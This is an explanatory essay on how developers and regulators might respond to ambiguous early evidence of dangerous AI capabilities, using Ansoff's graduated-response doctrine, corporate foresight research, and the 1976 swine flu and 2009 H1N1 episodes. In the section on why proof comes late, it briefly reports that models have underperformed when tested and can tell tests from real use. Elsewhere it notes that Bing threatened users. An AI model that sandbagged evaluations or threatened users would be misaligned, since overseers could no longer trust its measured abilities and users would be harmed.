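# Acting on ambiguous early evidence of dangerous AI capabilities

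## Why early evidence of dangerous AI abilities is ambiguous

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon. The tests seldom give a clear yes or no. More often they produce a precursor signal, an observation that makes it more likely that a dangerous ability exists or soon will, without proving it. Developers and regulators then have to decide how much to do in response. One approach is a graduated response, in which an organisation takes actions of increasing cost and commitment as the evidence gets stronger. Before modern AI, the management theorist Igor Ansoff proposed a version of this for companies facing vague threats. A graduated response matters for AI because safeguards take time to build, and a dangerous ability may arrive before they are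 ready.

### Frontier models and the stages of their life

A foundation model is an AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can serve many purposes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, reserves the term "frontier model" for the most capable of these. Its examples from March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which newer models have long since overtaken.

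A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could contribute to severe harm. Developers' policies mostly cover the same few. The first is help with biological or chemical weapons, where a model could act as an expert adviser to people who could never have found one. The second is autonomous cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software with little human direction. Policies also cover the automation of AI research, which harms nobody directly but could make every other ability arrive sooner. All of these capabilities also have legitimate uses. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders patch them, and one that can fix a failed laboratory procedure is useful to medicine, so a high test score is often a sign of both benefit and danger.

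The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review for governments, describes model development as a series of overlapping stages. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A developer can respond to a warning at any stage.

| Stage | What the developer does | How it can respond to a warning |
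|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gathers and cleans text, images and other material | Filter out dangerous knowledge |
| Pre-training | Runs that material through the model for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of chips or more | Pause the run, or guard the weights better |
| Post-training | Refines the model with feedback, testing as it goes | Train the model to refuse harmful requests, or test further |
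| Internal use | Puts the model to work inside the company | Limit who may use it and for what |
| Release | Offers access online, or publishes the weights | Delay, add filters, or admit only vetted users |
| After release | Watches how people use the model and updates it | Close accounts, add safeguards or withdraw access |

A model can do damage before its release, although public argument tends to centre on release. Thieves can steal the weights of a model that no customer has seen, and a model that automates AI research would do most of that work inside the company. Leading developers also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and outsiders know little about how developers use these systems. Publishing the weights is the only irreversible step, because the developer cannot recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards.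 A doubtful test result is therefore more tolerable early on, or when the model runs behind a service the developer can switch off.

### Why proof comes late

At least for weapons, it is easy to describe an experiment that would settle whether a model is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky gives one in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Determined people with no relevant training would get basic equipment and the model, and would try to produce and release a weapon. A second group would get everything except the model. The difference between the groups' results is the uplift, or how much better people do with the model than with the other resources they have. Nobody can run this experiment, because participants who succeeded would release a real weapon.

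Researchers can give participants laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of weapons work but involve a harmless organism. Such studies are expensive and slow, and weapons treaties and national security law restrict how realistic they can be. Most tests therefore ask questions about biology or chemistry that are strictly easier than advising on a real weapon. A model that fails these questions is unlikely to be much of an adviser. A high score is much less informative, because it removes a reason to think the model is safe but does not prove that it is dangerous.

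Models have been passing the easier tests of dangerous abilities for some time. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. This result leaves open whether a novice with o3 could have made a pathogen, because the novice would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues quotes a clear example of a precursor signal, OpenAI's April 2025 assessment that several biology evaluations showed its models "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices".

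Test results can also be too low or too high, so a developer can't simply adjust them in one direction. They are too low when elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance, falls short. Bengio and colleagues report cases in which outsiders added better software tools around a model and got stronger hacking performance than its pre-release tests had found. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and, in experiments, have underperformed when tested. A high score may reflect memory if the test questions were in the model's training data. Scores can also overstate a model's ability because success on well-defined problems often fails to carry over to messy real ones.

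Evidence about AI abilities can also become outdated quickly. According to Bengio and colleagues, early uplift studies mostly found small or statistically insignificant effects, but they had few participants and tested models that newer ones soon surpassed. A later study, on a newer model without safeguards, found substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon. The earlier results may still have been accurate for the older models. The same review cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. At that rate, if a study takes a year from design to publication, the newest models will by then handle tasks more than three times as complex (2 to the power 12/7 is about 3.3). A result can even become outdated for the model tested, since developers can improve a finished model with further post-training, better tools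 or more computing time per answer.

### The evidence dilemma and its two errors

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in their safety reports. In the first edition, which Bommasani and colleagues quote in the California report, they warned that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. But waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jumped suddenly. The dilemma is sharpest for capabilities such as enabling biological attacks. Evidence of that risk was still partial in 2025, and experts who had read the same material disagreed about whether large-scale harm was decades or months away. AI-assisted scams and fake intimate images, by contrast, have already caused documented harm, so the debate about them is over remedies.

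A false alarm is acting against a danger that does not exist, and a missed alarm is failing to act against one that does. Suppose a developer screens its models with a 100-question test of laboratory skill. Models that could guide a novice through a dangerous procedure score from 60 to 95, and models that could not score from 30 to 75, so a score of 68 could come from either kind. If the developer applies its strictest safeguards at 60, it catches every dangerous model but also burdens some harmless ones. If it waits until 76, it never burdens a harmless model but eventually releases a dangerous one without those safeguards. Moving the threshold between 60 and 76 only trades false alarms for missed ones. To reduce both, the developer needs a test on which the two groups' scores overlap less, and the tests that come closest to this are slow and expensive.

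The right threshold for acting on a warning depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, and those harms are hard to compare. A missed alarm could mean an irreversible catastrophe. The harms of a false alarm are easier to overlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists compliance costs that favour rich incumbents over startups, limits that cripple defensive uses of AI, and a chilling effect on research that nobody can measure because "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued". It also finds that preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If very powerful AI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the consequences could be severe; if it comes only in 2050, the early spending will still have bought testing facilities and trained people. That argument seems right for preparation, but it does not carry over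 to restrictions, which do the most harm when the danger turns out to be absent.

### How much evidence to ask for

The call for strong evidence first became prominent in the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the most advanced models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That month, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because major legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good. They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Others went further. The investor Martin Casado opposed any departure from existing regulation until the marginal risks are understood. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates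 of the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them against.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote all of these in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* and answer that such a standard can delay action indefinitely. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades calling for more research while the harm went on. They also argue that the available evidence tends to understate the risks. Companies choose what to disclose (Microsoft never published a public account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023), some harms are hard to measure, and a clean record can precede a disaster, as when the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was lost. Their main argument is that companies hold much of the information regulators need, so a government that waits for evidence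 before requiring disclosure may never get it.

The historical comparison is much weaker than the argument about disclosure. Tobacco companies had strong evidence and obscured it, whereas evidence about a new AI capability may not exist yet, even inside the company. Bommasani and colleagues, who use the tobacco and oil cases in the California report, say they do not mean to equate the motives of AI companies with those of the earlier industries.

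Casper and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish process regulation, which governs how developers work (registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents), from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. They want process rules at once but concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive ones. Bommasani and colleagues require strong evidence only for highly committal policy, and in the same paper they call for early-warning systems as soon as possible. Some disagreement remains over the burden on developers. Casper and colleagues treat the risk of excess paperwork as practically negligible, which a small developer might dispute. Neither side settles when partial evidence justifies an expensive step, such as holding back a finished model.

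A third group would scale action to the strength of the evidence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for starting before the evidence is certain, and compares this to home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes setting priorities by how urgent the risks are and how serious their consequences would be, then revising those priorities as evidence accumulates.

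The best-known tool of this kind is the if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability appears. The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In Karnofsky's example for the Carnegie Endowment, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Once a model can do that, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably defeat attempts to get such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet those conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. People can sign whether they expect the capability next year or never, since the doubters expect to do little more than testing. The strong-evidence camp had reached a similar idea. The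 2024 paper ends by proposing a blueprint that maps conditions, including specific model capabilities, to policy responses, and the news site Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. By the end of 2025, several large developers had built their safety policies around such commitments.

Agreeing on the form of an if-then commitment does not settle what should trigger it. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), capability thresholds are observable and to some extent measurable, but measuring a model's capabilities is not enough to fully assess its risk. Many thresholds are also vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) singles out the phrase "meaningful uplift", which identifies the right concern but does not quantify it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) warns that disputes over where a threshold lies, or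 whether a model has crossed it, can block coordinated action altogether.

A developer can add a safety buffer, so that a warning test triggers the promised response before the model reaches the dangerous level. This adds lead time, the interval between a signal and when the response must be in place. But it also lowers the threshold, as in the 100-question test, and so causes more false alarms. Any single threshold requires either the full response or none, while for most of a model's life the evidence lies somewhere between those extremes. Anthropic calls part of that range the "zone of ambiguity". Developers and regulators still have to decide what to do at each strength of evidence, from the first odd test result to near proof.

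## Ansoff's graduated response and its record in companies

Igor Ansoff (1918–2002) was a Russian-American mathematician who helped found strategic management, the academic study of how organisations choose their long-term direction. *Preparation, not prediction* (2026), an article on his legacy, stresses his interest in being ready to detect and respond to change rather than in predicting the future.

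Ansoff's doctrine of graduated response came out of the 1973 oil crisis. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, the Gulf states and OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, cut production while raising the price of crude by 17% and taxes on oil companies by 70%. The usual explanation for earlier business surprises was that the firms lacked modern forecasting and planning systems. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, pointed out that this explanation did not fit the oil crisis, because most of the firms it surprised had such systems.

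Ansoff blamed the kind of information that planning requires. To write a plan, managers want to know how large a threat is, when it will arrive and what each possible reaction would cost and earn. Vague early information about a break with the past, which Ansoff called "weak signals", contains almost none of this. Managers therefore set it aside until it becomes more specific, and by then they may have too little time to react. Ansoff proposed that a firm instead take whatever it knows today and work out which actions that knowledge can support.

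### Five states of knowledge

Ansoff divided the growth of knowledge about a threat or opportunity into five states, which he originally called "states of ignorance". Arnold (1981) lists them in *Strategische Unternehmensführung und das Konzept der "Schwachen Signale"*, a critical article in a German management journal. One example is the transistor, as seen by an American maker of vacuum tubes, the glass valves that amplified signals in early radios.

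In the vaguest state, managers have only a sense of threat. Around 1940, the tube maker's engineers know that tubes run hot, break easily and burn out. They are sure somebody will try to replace tubes, but they cannot say who or with what.

Next, managers know the source of the threat. During the 1940s, before any working device exists, research on semiconductors (crystals such as germanium whose conductivity physicists can control) becomes a plausible source of a replacement.

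The threat becomes concrete in December 1947, when researchers at Bell Laboratories demonstrate the transistor, a small amplifier with no heated filament. The tube maker can now describe the threat and begin to guess which products the transistor will hurt first, but it still doesn't know how to respond.

A concrete response becomes possible later, in 1952, when Bell's manufacturing arm licenses the technology to other companies. The tube maker can then draw up a programme with a budget, staff and timetable, although it cannot yet tell whether the programme will make money.

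In the last state, the outcome is concrete too. Managers know enough about manufacturing costs and demand to calculate what the response will earn. Conventional planning assumes managers already have this information. By the time the tube maker reaches this state, some competitors are already selling transistor products.

These states measure how specific the knowledge of a threat is, not how probable the threat is. A manager can be nearly certain that something is coming and know nothing else about it, or can describe a threat in detail and doubt that it will ever arrive. Ansoff's scale is useful when the threat is vague, but much less so when it is unclear whether the threat is real. This limits its use for AI, where developers can often describe the dangerous capability precisely and are unsure only whether a model has it.

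### Six responses and when they become feasible

Ansoff distinguished three kinds of response: awareness, flexibility and direct action. A firm can direct each outwards, at its relationship with the environment, or inwards, at its own organisation, which makes six strategies.

A firm builds awareness outwardly by watching its surroundings and inwardly by examining its own strengths and weaknesses, including how badly a given loss would hurt. Flexibility means being able to change course without yet choosing a new one. A firm gains outward flexibility by spreading its business over several markets and technologies, so that no single shock can ruin it, and inward flexibility from cash reserves, adaptable factories and staff who can do more than one job. Direct action targets the particular threat. The firm can act inwardly by building readiness, which means acquiring the skills, equipment and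 contingency plans it would need, or outwardly by entering or leaving a market, launching a product or signing a contract.

The next step is to match the responses to the states of knowledge. Each row of the table shows what a firm can add to the responses above it.

| State of knowledge | Response that becomes feasible | What the tube maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of a threat | Awareness, outward and inward | Follow research on amplifiers; work out how much of its profit depends on tubes |
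| Source of the threat | Flexibility, outward and inward | Develop some products that do not need tubes; hire a few physicists; keep more cash |
| Concrete threat | Direct action inside the firm (readiness) | Build a small laboratory line; draft plans for a fall in tube sales |
| Concrete response | Direct action outside the firm | Buy a licence, launch a transistor product, cut back tube sales |
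| Concrete outcome | All of these, with full financial planning | Compare expected returns and move investment accordingly |

This matching is only an outline, and the boundaries between the rows are not strict. A cautious firm may hold extra cash before it senses any threat, and a bold one may buy into a new technology before it has a proper programme. The order matters more than the boundaries, since most of the responses become available before the firm knows what it will finally do.

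The early steps also suit vague information because they are useful against many threats. If semiconductors had failed, the tube maker's cash and its less specialised engineers would still have had some value, while a transistor factory would have had none. As knowledge improves, the firm can justify steps that help against only one threat.

Early steps have drawbacks, however. Idle cash earns little, and a firm that spreads itself over several technologies may do none of them well. Arnold complains that Ansoff never examined how greater flexibility affects a firm's costs, structure or technology. This omission is serious because the case for acting early depends on the early steps having only small drawbacks.

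### The race between knowledge and time

Suppose a firm's knowledge of a threat reaches a given state at time *t*, the threat strikes at time *T*, and the response takes *R*. If the firm waits for that state before doing anything, it can respond in time only if *t* + *R* is no later than *T*. Better forecasting makes *t* earlier, while Ansoff's method lets the firm complete part of the response before *t*.

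In an invented example, a firm first senses a threat in month 0. It learns the source in month 12, the concrete threat in month 24, a concrete response in month 36 and the concrete outcome in month 44. The threat strikes in month 48. An adequate response takes 24 months: 6 to investigate, 10 to build skills and equipment, and 8 to launch a new product.

If the firm waits until it can calculate the outcome, it starts in month 44 and finishes in month 68, 20 months too late. In a graduated response, it does the same work in stages, starting each one as soon as it knows enough and has finished the previous one. It investigates from month 0 to month 6. It starts building in month 24, when the threat becomes concrete, and finishes in month 34. The launch runs from month 36 to month 44, ending four months before the threat strikes.

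If everything outside the firm happens twice as fast, the threat becomes concrete in month 12, the response in month 18 and the outcome in month 22, with impact in month 24. The waiting firm finishes in month 46, 22 months late. The graduated firm builds from month 12 to month 22 and launches by month 30, still six months late. In the slower case the firm had to wait for knowledge before it could launch, but here the knowledge arrives first and the firm's own work delays the launch. Shortening that work or starting to build on weaker information would help, but more scanning would not help much.

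Ansoff accepted that some surprises would get through whatever a firm did. Arnold describes how Ansoff's scheme adds a second line of defence by preparing the organisation to manage crises quickly, much as a fire brigade prepares for fires without knowing where they will start.

However, the comparison requires the date of impact, which a firm with only a weak signal seldom knows. Arnold pointed out in 1981 that managers need to know the interval between signal and event in advance to decide when to stop waiting, and that Ansoff gives no way of finding it. A partial answer is that the firm's response time, *R*, is much easier to estimate than the time until impact, *T*, because *R* depends mostly on the firm itself. A company that knows its response takes two years can at least ask whether it can count on two years' warning.

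### Strong signals, weak signals and the annual plan

Annual planning adds further delay, because if a signal arrives just after managers finish the plan, they may not consider it for most of a year. Ansoff (1980) therefore described, in *Strategic issue management*, a system for spotting important trends and events early and responding in "real time". Managers keep a running list of strategic issues, meaning developments that could seriously affect the firm, and deal with each when it needs attention.

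He described two versions. In a strong-signal system, managers wait until an issue is clear enough to estimate its impact and design a response, then act without waiting for the next planning cycle. In a weak-signal system, they also take partial steps beforehand, following the table. The 1980 paper compares both with periodic planning and proposes criteria for choosing among the three.

One such criterion follows from the timing argument: a strong-signal system is good enough if the firm can complete its whole response between the time a concrete response becomes possible and the impact. In the slower example that interval is 12 months, from month 36 to month 48. A firm that could respond in ten months would gain little by reacting to vague hints, and by waiting it would avoid false alarms. A firm that needed 24 months would finish a year late. Slow organisations therefore need weak signals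 more than fast ones in the same market, and a single firm might sensibly use the strong-signal system for price changes and the weak-signal system for new technologies.

### Do prepared firms do better?

Ansoff's two papers argue for the doctrine. The closest thing to evidence that it improves company performance is a study of corporate foresight, the practices firms use to look for coming changes and prepare for them. *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance* (Rohrbeck and Kum, 2018) surveyed large European multinationals in autumn 2008 and looked at their results in 2015. Rohrbeck and Kum invited 467 firms with annual revenues above €100 million, of which 135 took part and 83 gave complete and consistent answers. They found profit figures for 70 of these, and only 42 had publicly traded shares.

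Managers in areas such as innovation and market research rated their own firms on 35 items about foresight practices and 10 about how complex and volatile the firm's environment was. Rohrbeck and Kum sorted the practices into perceiving change, working out what it means (which they call "prospecting") and probing it through experiments and new ventures. They gave each group of practices a level from 1 to 4 and took the lowest level as the firm's maturity, on the theory that the weakest group limits the whole process. They took the higher of complexity and volatility as the firm's need for foresight.

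A firm counted as "vigilant" if its maturity matched its need, "vulnerable" if it fell one level short, "in danger" if it fell further short, and "neurotic" if it did more foresight than it needed. The scoring used each firm's lowest score for practices and its highest for need, which made a shortfall more likely. The finding that 48% of firms were underprepared therefore partly reflects the scoring.

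The figures below come from the study and from Rohrbeck (2018), lecture slides that break the results down further. Profitability here means earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation.

| Group in 2008 | Average profitability, 2015 | Average growth in market value, 2008–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilant | 16% | 75% |
| Vulnerable | 10% | 38% |
| In danger | 9% | −1% |
| Neurotic | 10% | −6% |
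| All firms | 12% | 25% |

Rohrbeck and Kum also compared each firm with its own industry, which matters because some industries are more profitable than others. Vigilant firms made up 63% of the outperformers (the top fifth of their industries by profitability) but only 24% of the underperformers (the bottom fifth). No neurotic or endangered firm was among the outperformers.

These are big differences between very small groups. The study describes ten vigilant firms that became or remained outperformers. If these are all of them, there were about 16 outperformers in total, and reclassifying three firms would cut the 63% to 44%. Rohrbeck and Kum treated any difference above 15% as significant, regardless of group size. They did not use conventional significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce such a gap.

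Causation is even harder to establish. Well-run firms might be good at foresight and at everything else, in which case the foresight might not contribute to their performance. If so, the better-prepared firms should already have been doing better in 2008. Rohrbeck and Kum compared preparedness with performance in that year and found that the outperformers were on average less prepared than the underperformers, so good management in general doesn't fully explain the result.

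But the same finding suggests another explanation. Prepared firms were more often doing badly in 2008, and firms that start low have more room to rise. That could explain some of the movement between performance groups, in which 40% of vigilant firms moved up and only 9% of the others did. A drift back towards the average would not by itself put the prepared firms ahead in 2015, so something else probably helped them, though not necessarily foresight. Rohrbeck and Kum cite research showing that firms expecting disappointing returns spend more on research and development. A worried company in 2008 might have started a foresight unit, raised its research budget and replaced its chief executive, and any later gains would appear in the survey as a result of the foresight unit. The comparison of market values also starts in a year of financial crisis, when share prices were an unusual baseline.

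The neurotic firms performed poorly, which may mean that a company can look too hard for threats. But only about 13 of the original 83 firms (16%) were in this group, and not all of those had a stock market value, so there are too few to show much about how excessive vigilance affects performance.

Ansoff's wider theory of strategic success has a similar structure. He rated the turbulence of a firm's environment on a scale, rated the firm's strategy and capabilities on matching scales, and predicted the best performance when all three ratings matched. Researchers around him, many of them doctoral students, tested this on firms in several industries and generally found better results when the gaps were smaller. *Ansoff revisited* (Moussetis, 2011) describes Ansoff's work after 1990 as the empirical side of his theory and says that academics have largely overlooked it. This work supports the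 idea that firms do better when they fit their environment, but a firm can do so without ever having acted on a weak signal.

### Firms that saw the signal and still lost

In the most familiar cases, the companies had the information. Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones (2023) give four examples in *Building Hyper-Awareness*: Nokia overlooked the rise of smartphones, Xerox disregarded the graphical user interface (the windows and icons that replaced typed commands), Kodak discounted digital photography, and Mattel ignored girls' changing tastes while the rival Bratz brand grew. They say all four had good ways of detecting weak signals, and most had the resources to respond.

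Kodak and Xerox are difficult cases for Ansoff's doctrine, which relies heavily on early information. Kodak built a digital camera in its own laboratory in 1975, the year of Ansoff's paper, and Xerox's researchers had a computer with a graphical interface even earlier. Both firms had much more than a vague sense of threat, and they would have learned nothing new from more scanning.

Shankar and colleagues attribute the failure to interpretation, the stage at which managers decide what a signal means and whether it matters, and consider it the weakest part of the process. Managers fit odd news into what they already believe, the people who notice it may be far from the chief executive, and nobody puts the scattered pieces together. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* reports a related finding from research on 118 companies. The most vigilant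 companies stood out for being more systematic in deciding where to look and how to explore what they found, rather than for their tools and methods.

The essay *Weak signals* likewise questions the habit of blaming strategic surprise on a failure to separate signals from noise. It also cites Nokia's success in noticing changes in consumer behaviour in the early 1990s by spending time with the most advanced customers. Nokia's later failure over smartphones makes it hard to treat sensitivity to weak signals as a fixed quality of a company.

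A company can also interpret a signal correctly and act on it, yet have no available response that would preserve its old business. Kodak moved into digital cameras and led the American market for them in 2005, but they earned far less than film had, and phones soon replaced many of them. The popular version of the Kodak story leaves out this response and its limits, which is a reason to be wary of the other three stories as well.

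Shell is the usual example of success. In 1965 it began long-term planning with scenarios, which are detailed stories about different possible futures. According to Polytechnique Insights, the purpose was to change how decision-makers thought about an uncertain future, without predicting it, and Shell seemed to have anticipated the oil crisis. According to the same account, scenario planning succeeds when it is built into routines such as strategy and risk management. That fits the failures above, where information existed but did not lead to a decision. However, this is only one case, and people retell it because it ended well.

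### The hindsight objection and other criticisms

Within a few years of Ansoff's first papers on the subject, Arnold raised the most damaging objection, that weak signals may be only the pieces of information that people can identify as signals after the event. He quotes a German proverb that everyone is wiser on the way home from the town hall. If he is right, a system built on weak signals gives its warnings late.

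A firm's scanning team might record about 200 developments a year, of which four turn out to matter. Anyone who later studies the firm's troubles will find those four warnings in the files and wonder how managers missed them. The other 196 never become case studies. If the firm had spent €100,000 investigating each of the 200, it would have paid €20 million for four useful warnings, or €5 million each. That might be a bargain or a waste, depending on the losses it prevented, but a study that starts from the four cannot show which. The stories of Kodak and Xerox have this defect, as do the case descriptions in Rohrbeck and Kum, who chose which firms to examine after learning how they had performed.

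The best defence of Ansoff's method is that it does not require managers to pick out the right four. They can respond cheaply to all 200 and spend more only on those that become clearer. Flexibility also protects against threats that nobody has noticed. The logic is sound, but it makes the method depend on the cost of the responses instead of on prediction, and Ansoff did not examine that cost.

The vagueness of the concept makes the objection harder to answer. Arnold found that Ansoff barely discussed what a weak signal is and gave no way to recognise one. In 1982 Ansoff and two co-authors supplied a definition: an early indication of a change that managers expect to have a very significant impact, but whose workings they cannot yet describe well enough to compute its size or design a specific response. This helps, though it is still hard to know that an indication is "early" until the change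 arrives. In their journal article *Weak signals*, Holopainen and Toivonen concede that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition, but argue that later research on the future has deepened it by relating weak signals to strong ones and to trends.

Some researchers call a signal "weak" when the information is ambiguous, others when it is merely new or easy to overlook. A signal's weakness also depends on who is looking. A trend that was obvious to a semiconductor physicist in 1950 might have been barely visible to a vacuum tube salesman, so a company's grading of a signal partly reflects its own expertise. *Weak signals as a flexible framing space for enhanced management and decision-making* calls for re-examining some of the field's basic hypotheses and accounting for the biases of analysts and the organisations that commission them.

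Arnold also accused Ansoff of circular reasoning. When information is vaguest, Ansoff recommends monitoring the environment and analysing threats, so his advice to a firm that picks up a weak signal is to look for signals. This seems a little unfair, because following up a particular hint is different from keeping a general watch, and it is a real response if the result could change what the firm does next. The criticism does apply to a company that keeps commissioning reports without deciding in advance what would make it act.

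Arnold's remaining objections are about how managers behave. Ansoff seems to assume that managers can absorb unlimited information, and that they already have some idea of what they are looking for, without which a signal is just noise. He also assumes that they want to use the signals for the good of the firm. Vague information gives managers room to pursue their own aims, since almost any project can be presented as preparation for something. A permanent sense of crisis also wears off, and Arnold compares managers who work under one to a driver who concentrates hard for the whole journey and ends up inattentive. The evidence on interpretation has borne out Arnold's worry about absorbing information, and Ansoff's scheme has no good way to prevent this loss of attention.

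### What remains a recommendation

Researchers have tested whether firms with suitable foresight later do better, and whether firms that fit their environment tend to be more successful. But Ansoff's five states, the responses he matched to them and his claim that acting in steps beats waiting still rest mainly on argument and example. Rohrbeck and Kum did not record when a firm received a particular signal, what it knew at the time or how it responded, so their "vigilant" group could include a firm that built excellent scenarios and then waited for certainty.

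A proper test would need a list of signals recorded as they arrived, including those that came to nothing, with the action taken on each and its cost. The closest example is Shankar and colleagues' study of 139 trial projects between a German mobility company and outside startups, which covers failures as well as successes. Each project was a small, time-limited experiment on a technology or market that might matter to the company. About 15 innovations ended up in its products, services or processes, and other projects exposed dead ends, which the company then dropped.

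Shankar and colleagues used the projects and 15 interviews to describe four ways of making a weak signal clearer, such as moving closer to its source. They did not design the study to measure whether the experiments benefited the company. It doesn't compare the company with similar ones that waited or report the losses avoided, and one of its three authors works there. The results suggest that cheap experiments are a sensible early response, but they don't show how often a firm should move on to an expensive response. Public agencies that issue graded warnings of storms and epidemics have to make that choice much more often, and in public.

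## How graded alarms have worked in epidemics, storms and security

American health officials faced that choice in 1976, after a few soldiers caught an unusual strain of flu. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what followed. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote it for Joseph Califano, the health secretary who inherited the resulting vaccination programme and wanted lessons for next time.

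### Making a vaccine and giving it

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill, and one who had refused to go to hospital died after an overnight hike. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the men, including the one who died. Scientists blamed a virus of this type for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to such a virus. Further tests brought the confirmed cases to 13 and suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. But investigators found no spread among people anywhere else, and no laboratory test could show how deadly the virus was.

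On 10 March a committee of outside experts met to advise the CDC on vaccines. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none gave a figure at the meeting. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in eggs and needed an order within about two weeks to make enough by winter. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what would make the government stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, but according to a reporter in the room, nobody answered him.

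David Sencer, the CDC's director, then combined manufacturing, planning, mass vaccination and surveillance in a single $134 million proposal, which the government had to accept or refuse before the egg deadline. Neustadt and Fineberg object that only manufacturing was that urgent.

Officials expressed less uncertainty as the proposal moved up through the government. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Within days, Health Secretary David Mathews told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. Mathews had merged the question of whether the virus would spread with that of how severe it would be. If it had a 2% chance of spreading and a 2% chance of being as deadly as the 1918 flu if it spread, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was 1 in 2,500. Even if both chances were 20%, it was 1 in 25.

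President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in eleven weeks. In that time, doctors found one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. The government suspended the programme in December because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal illness that seemed to be about eleven times as common among vaccinated people. The risk was 1 in 105,000 according to the CDC's figures, with one death per 2 million people vaccinated, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people.

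Sencer had a serious reason to vaccinate in advance. The vaccine took two weeks to work, but the virus could make someone ill in days, and air travellers could meanwhile carry it across the country. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that in the 1957 pandemic, Americans had received only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began.

Neustadt and Fineberg would have made the vaccine and announced a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics told them that, with the vaccine already made, they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of the virus's return. Two months may be too long for flu, so waiting could have led to many deaths if the pandemic had come.

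Stockpiling the vaccine and waiting to inject it would have saved little of the planned $134 million, because the vaccine itself accounted for $100 million. But waiting would have avoided nearly all the injuries, as well as more than 4,100 lawsuits, which Hansen and Tickner say led to $83 million in compensation. In Ansoff's table, the stockpile counts as readiness and the injections as direct action.

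In January 1977 the ordinary Victoria strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. Officials had mixed the government's remaining Victoria vaccine with swine flu vaccine, so Califano could not release one without the other, and he released both.

The programme also had no agreed way to change its plans. During 1976, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. The CDC reconsidered the programme three times, by Sencer's account, but nobody had written down which findings would alter it. A pandemic was still described as "possible" in July, as it had been in March.

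Hansen and Tickner are more forgiving, arguing that even in hindsight mass vaccination was not obviously an overreaction, given what scientists then believed and how many people might have died. Their argument seems right about ordering the vaccine in March, but much less convincing about starting to inject it in October, after more than seven months without a second outbreak.

### Levels that measured spread but not severity

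Three decades later, Fineberg chaired the committee that reviewed how the World Health Organization (WHO) had handled the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. WHO used a scale of numbered phases, ending with a pandemic at Phase 6. The committee explained in the World Health Assembly's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011) that the official definition of a pandemic depended only on how far a virus had spread.

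This had seemed adequate because planners had spent a decade preparing mainly for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but seldom passed between people. If such a virus had begun to spread easily, planners could have assumed it would kill large numbers. H1N1 reached several countries within days, but the vast majority of patients did not need hospital treatment. Governments therefore learned little from Phase 6 about how much danger their citizens were in, yet it triggered some of their advance contracts to buy vaccine.

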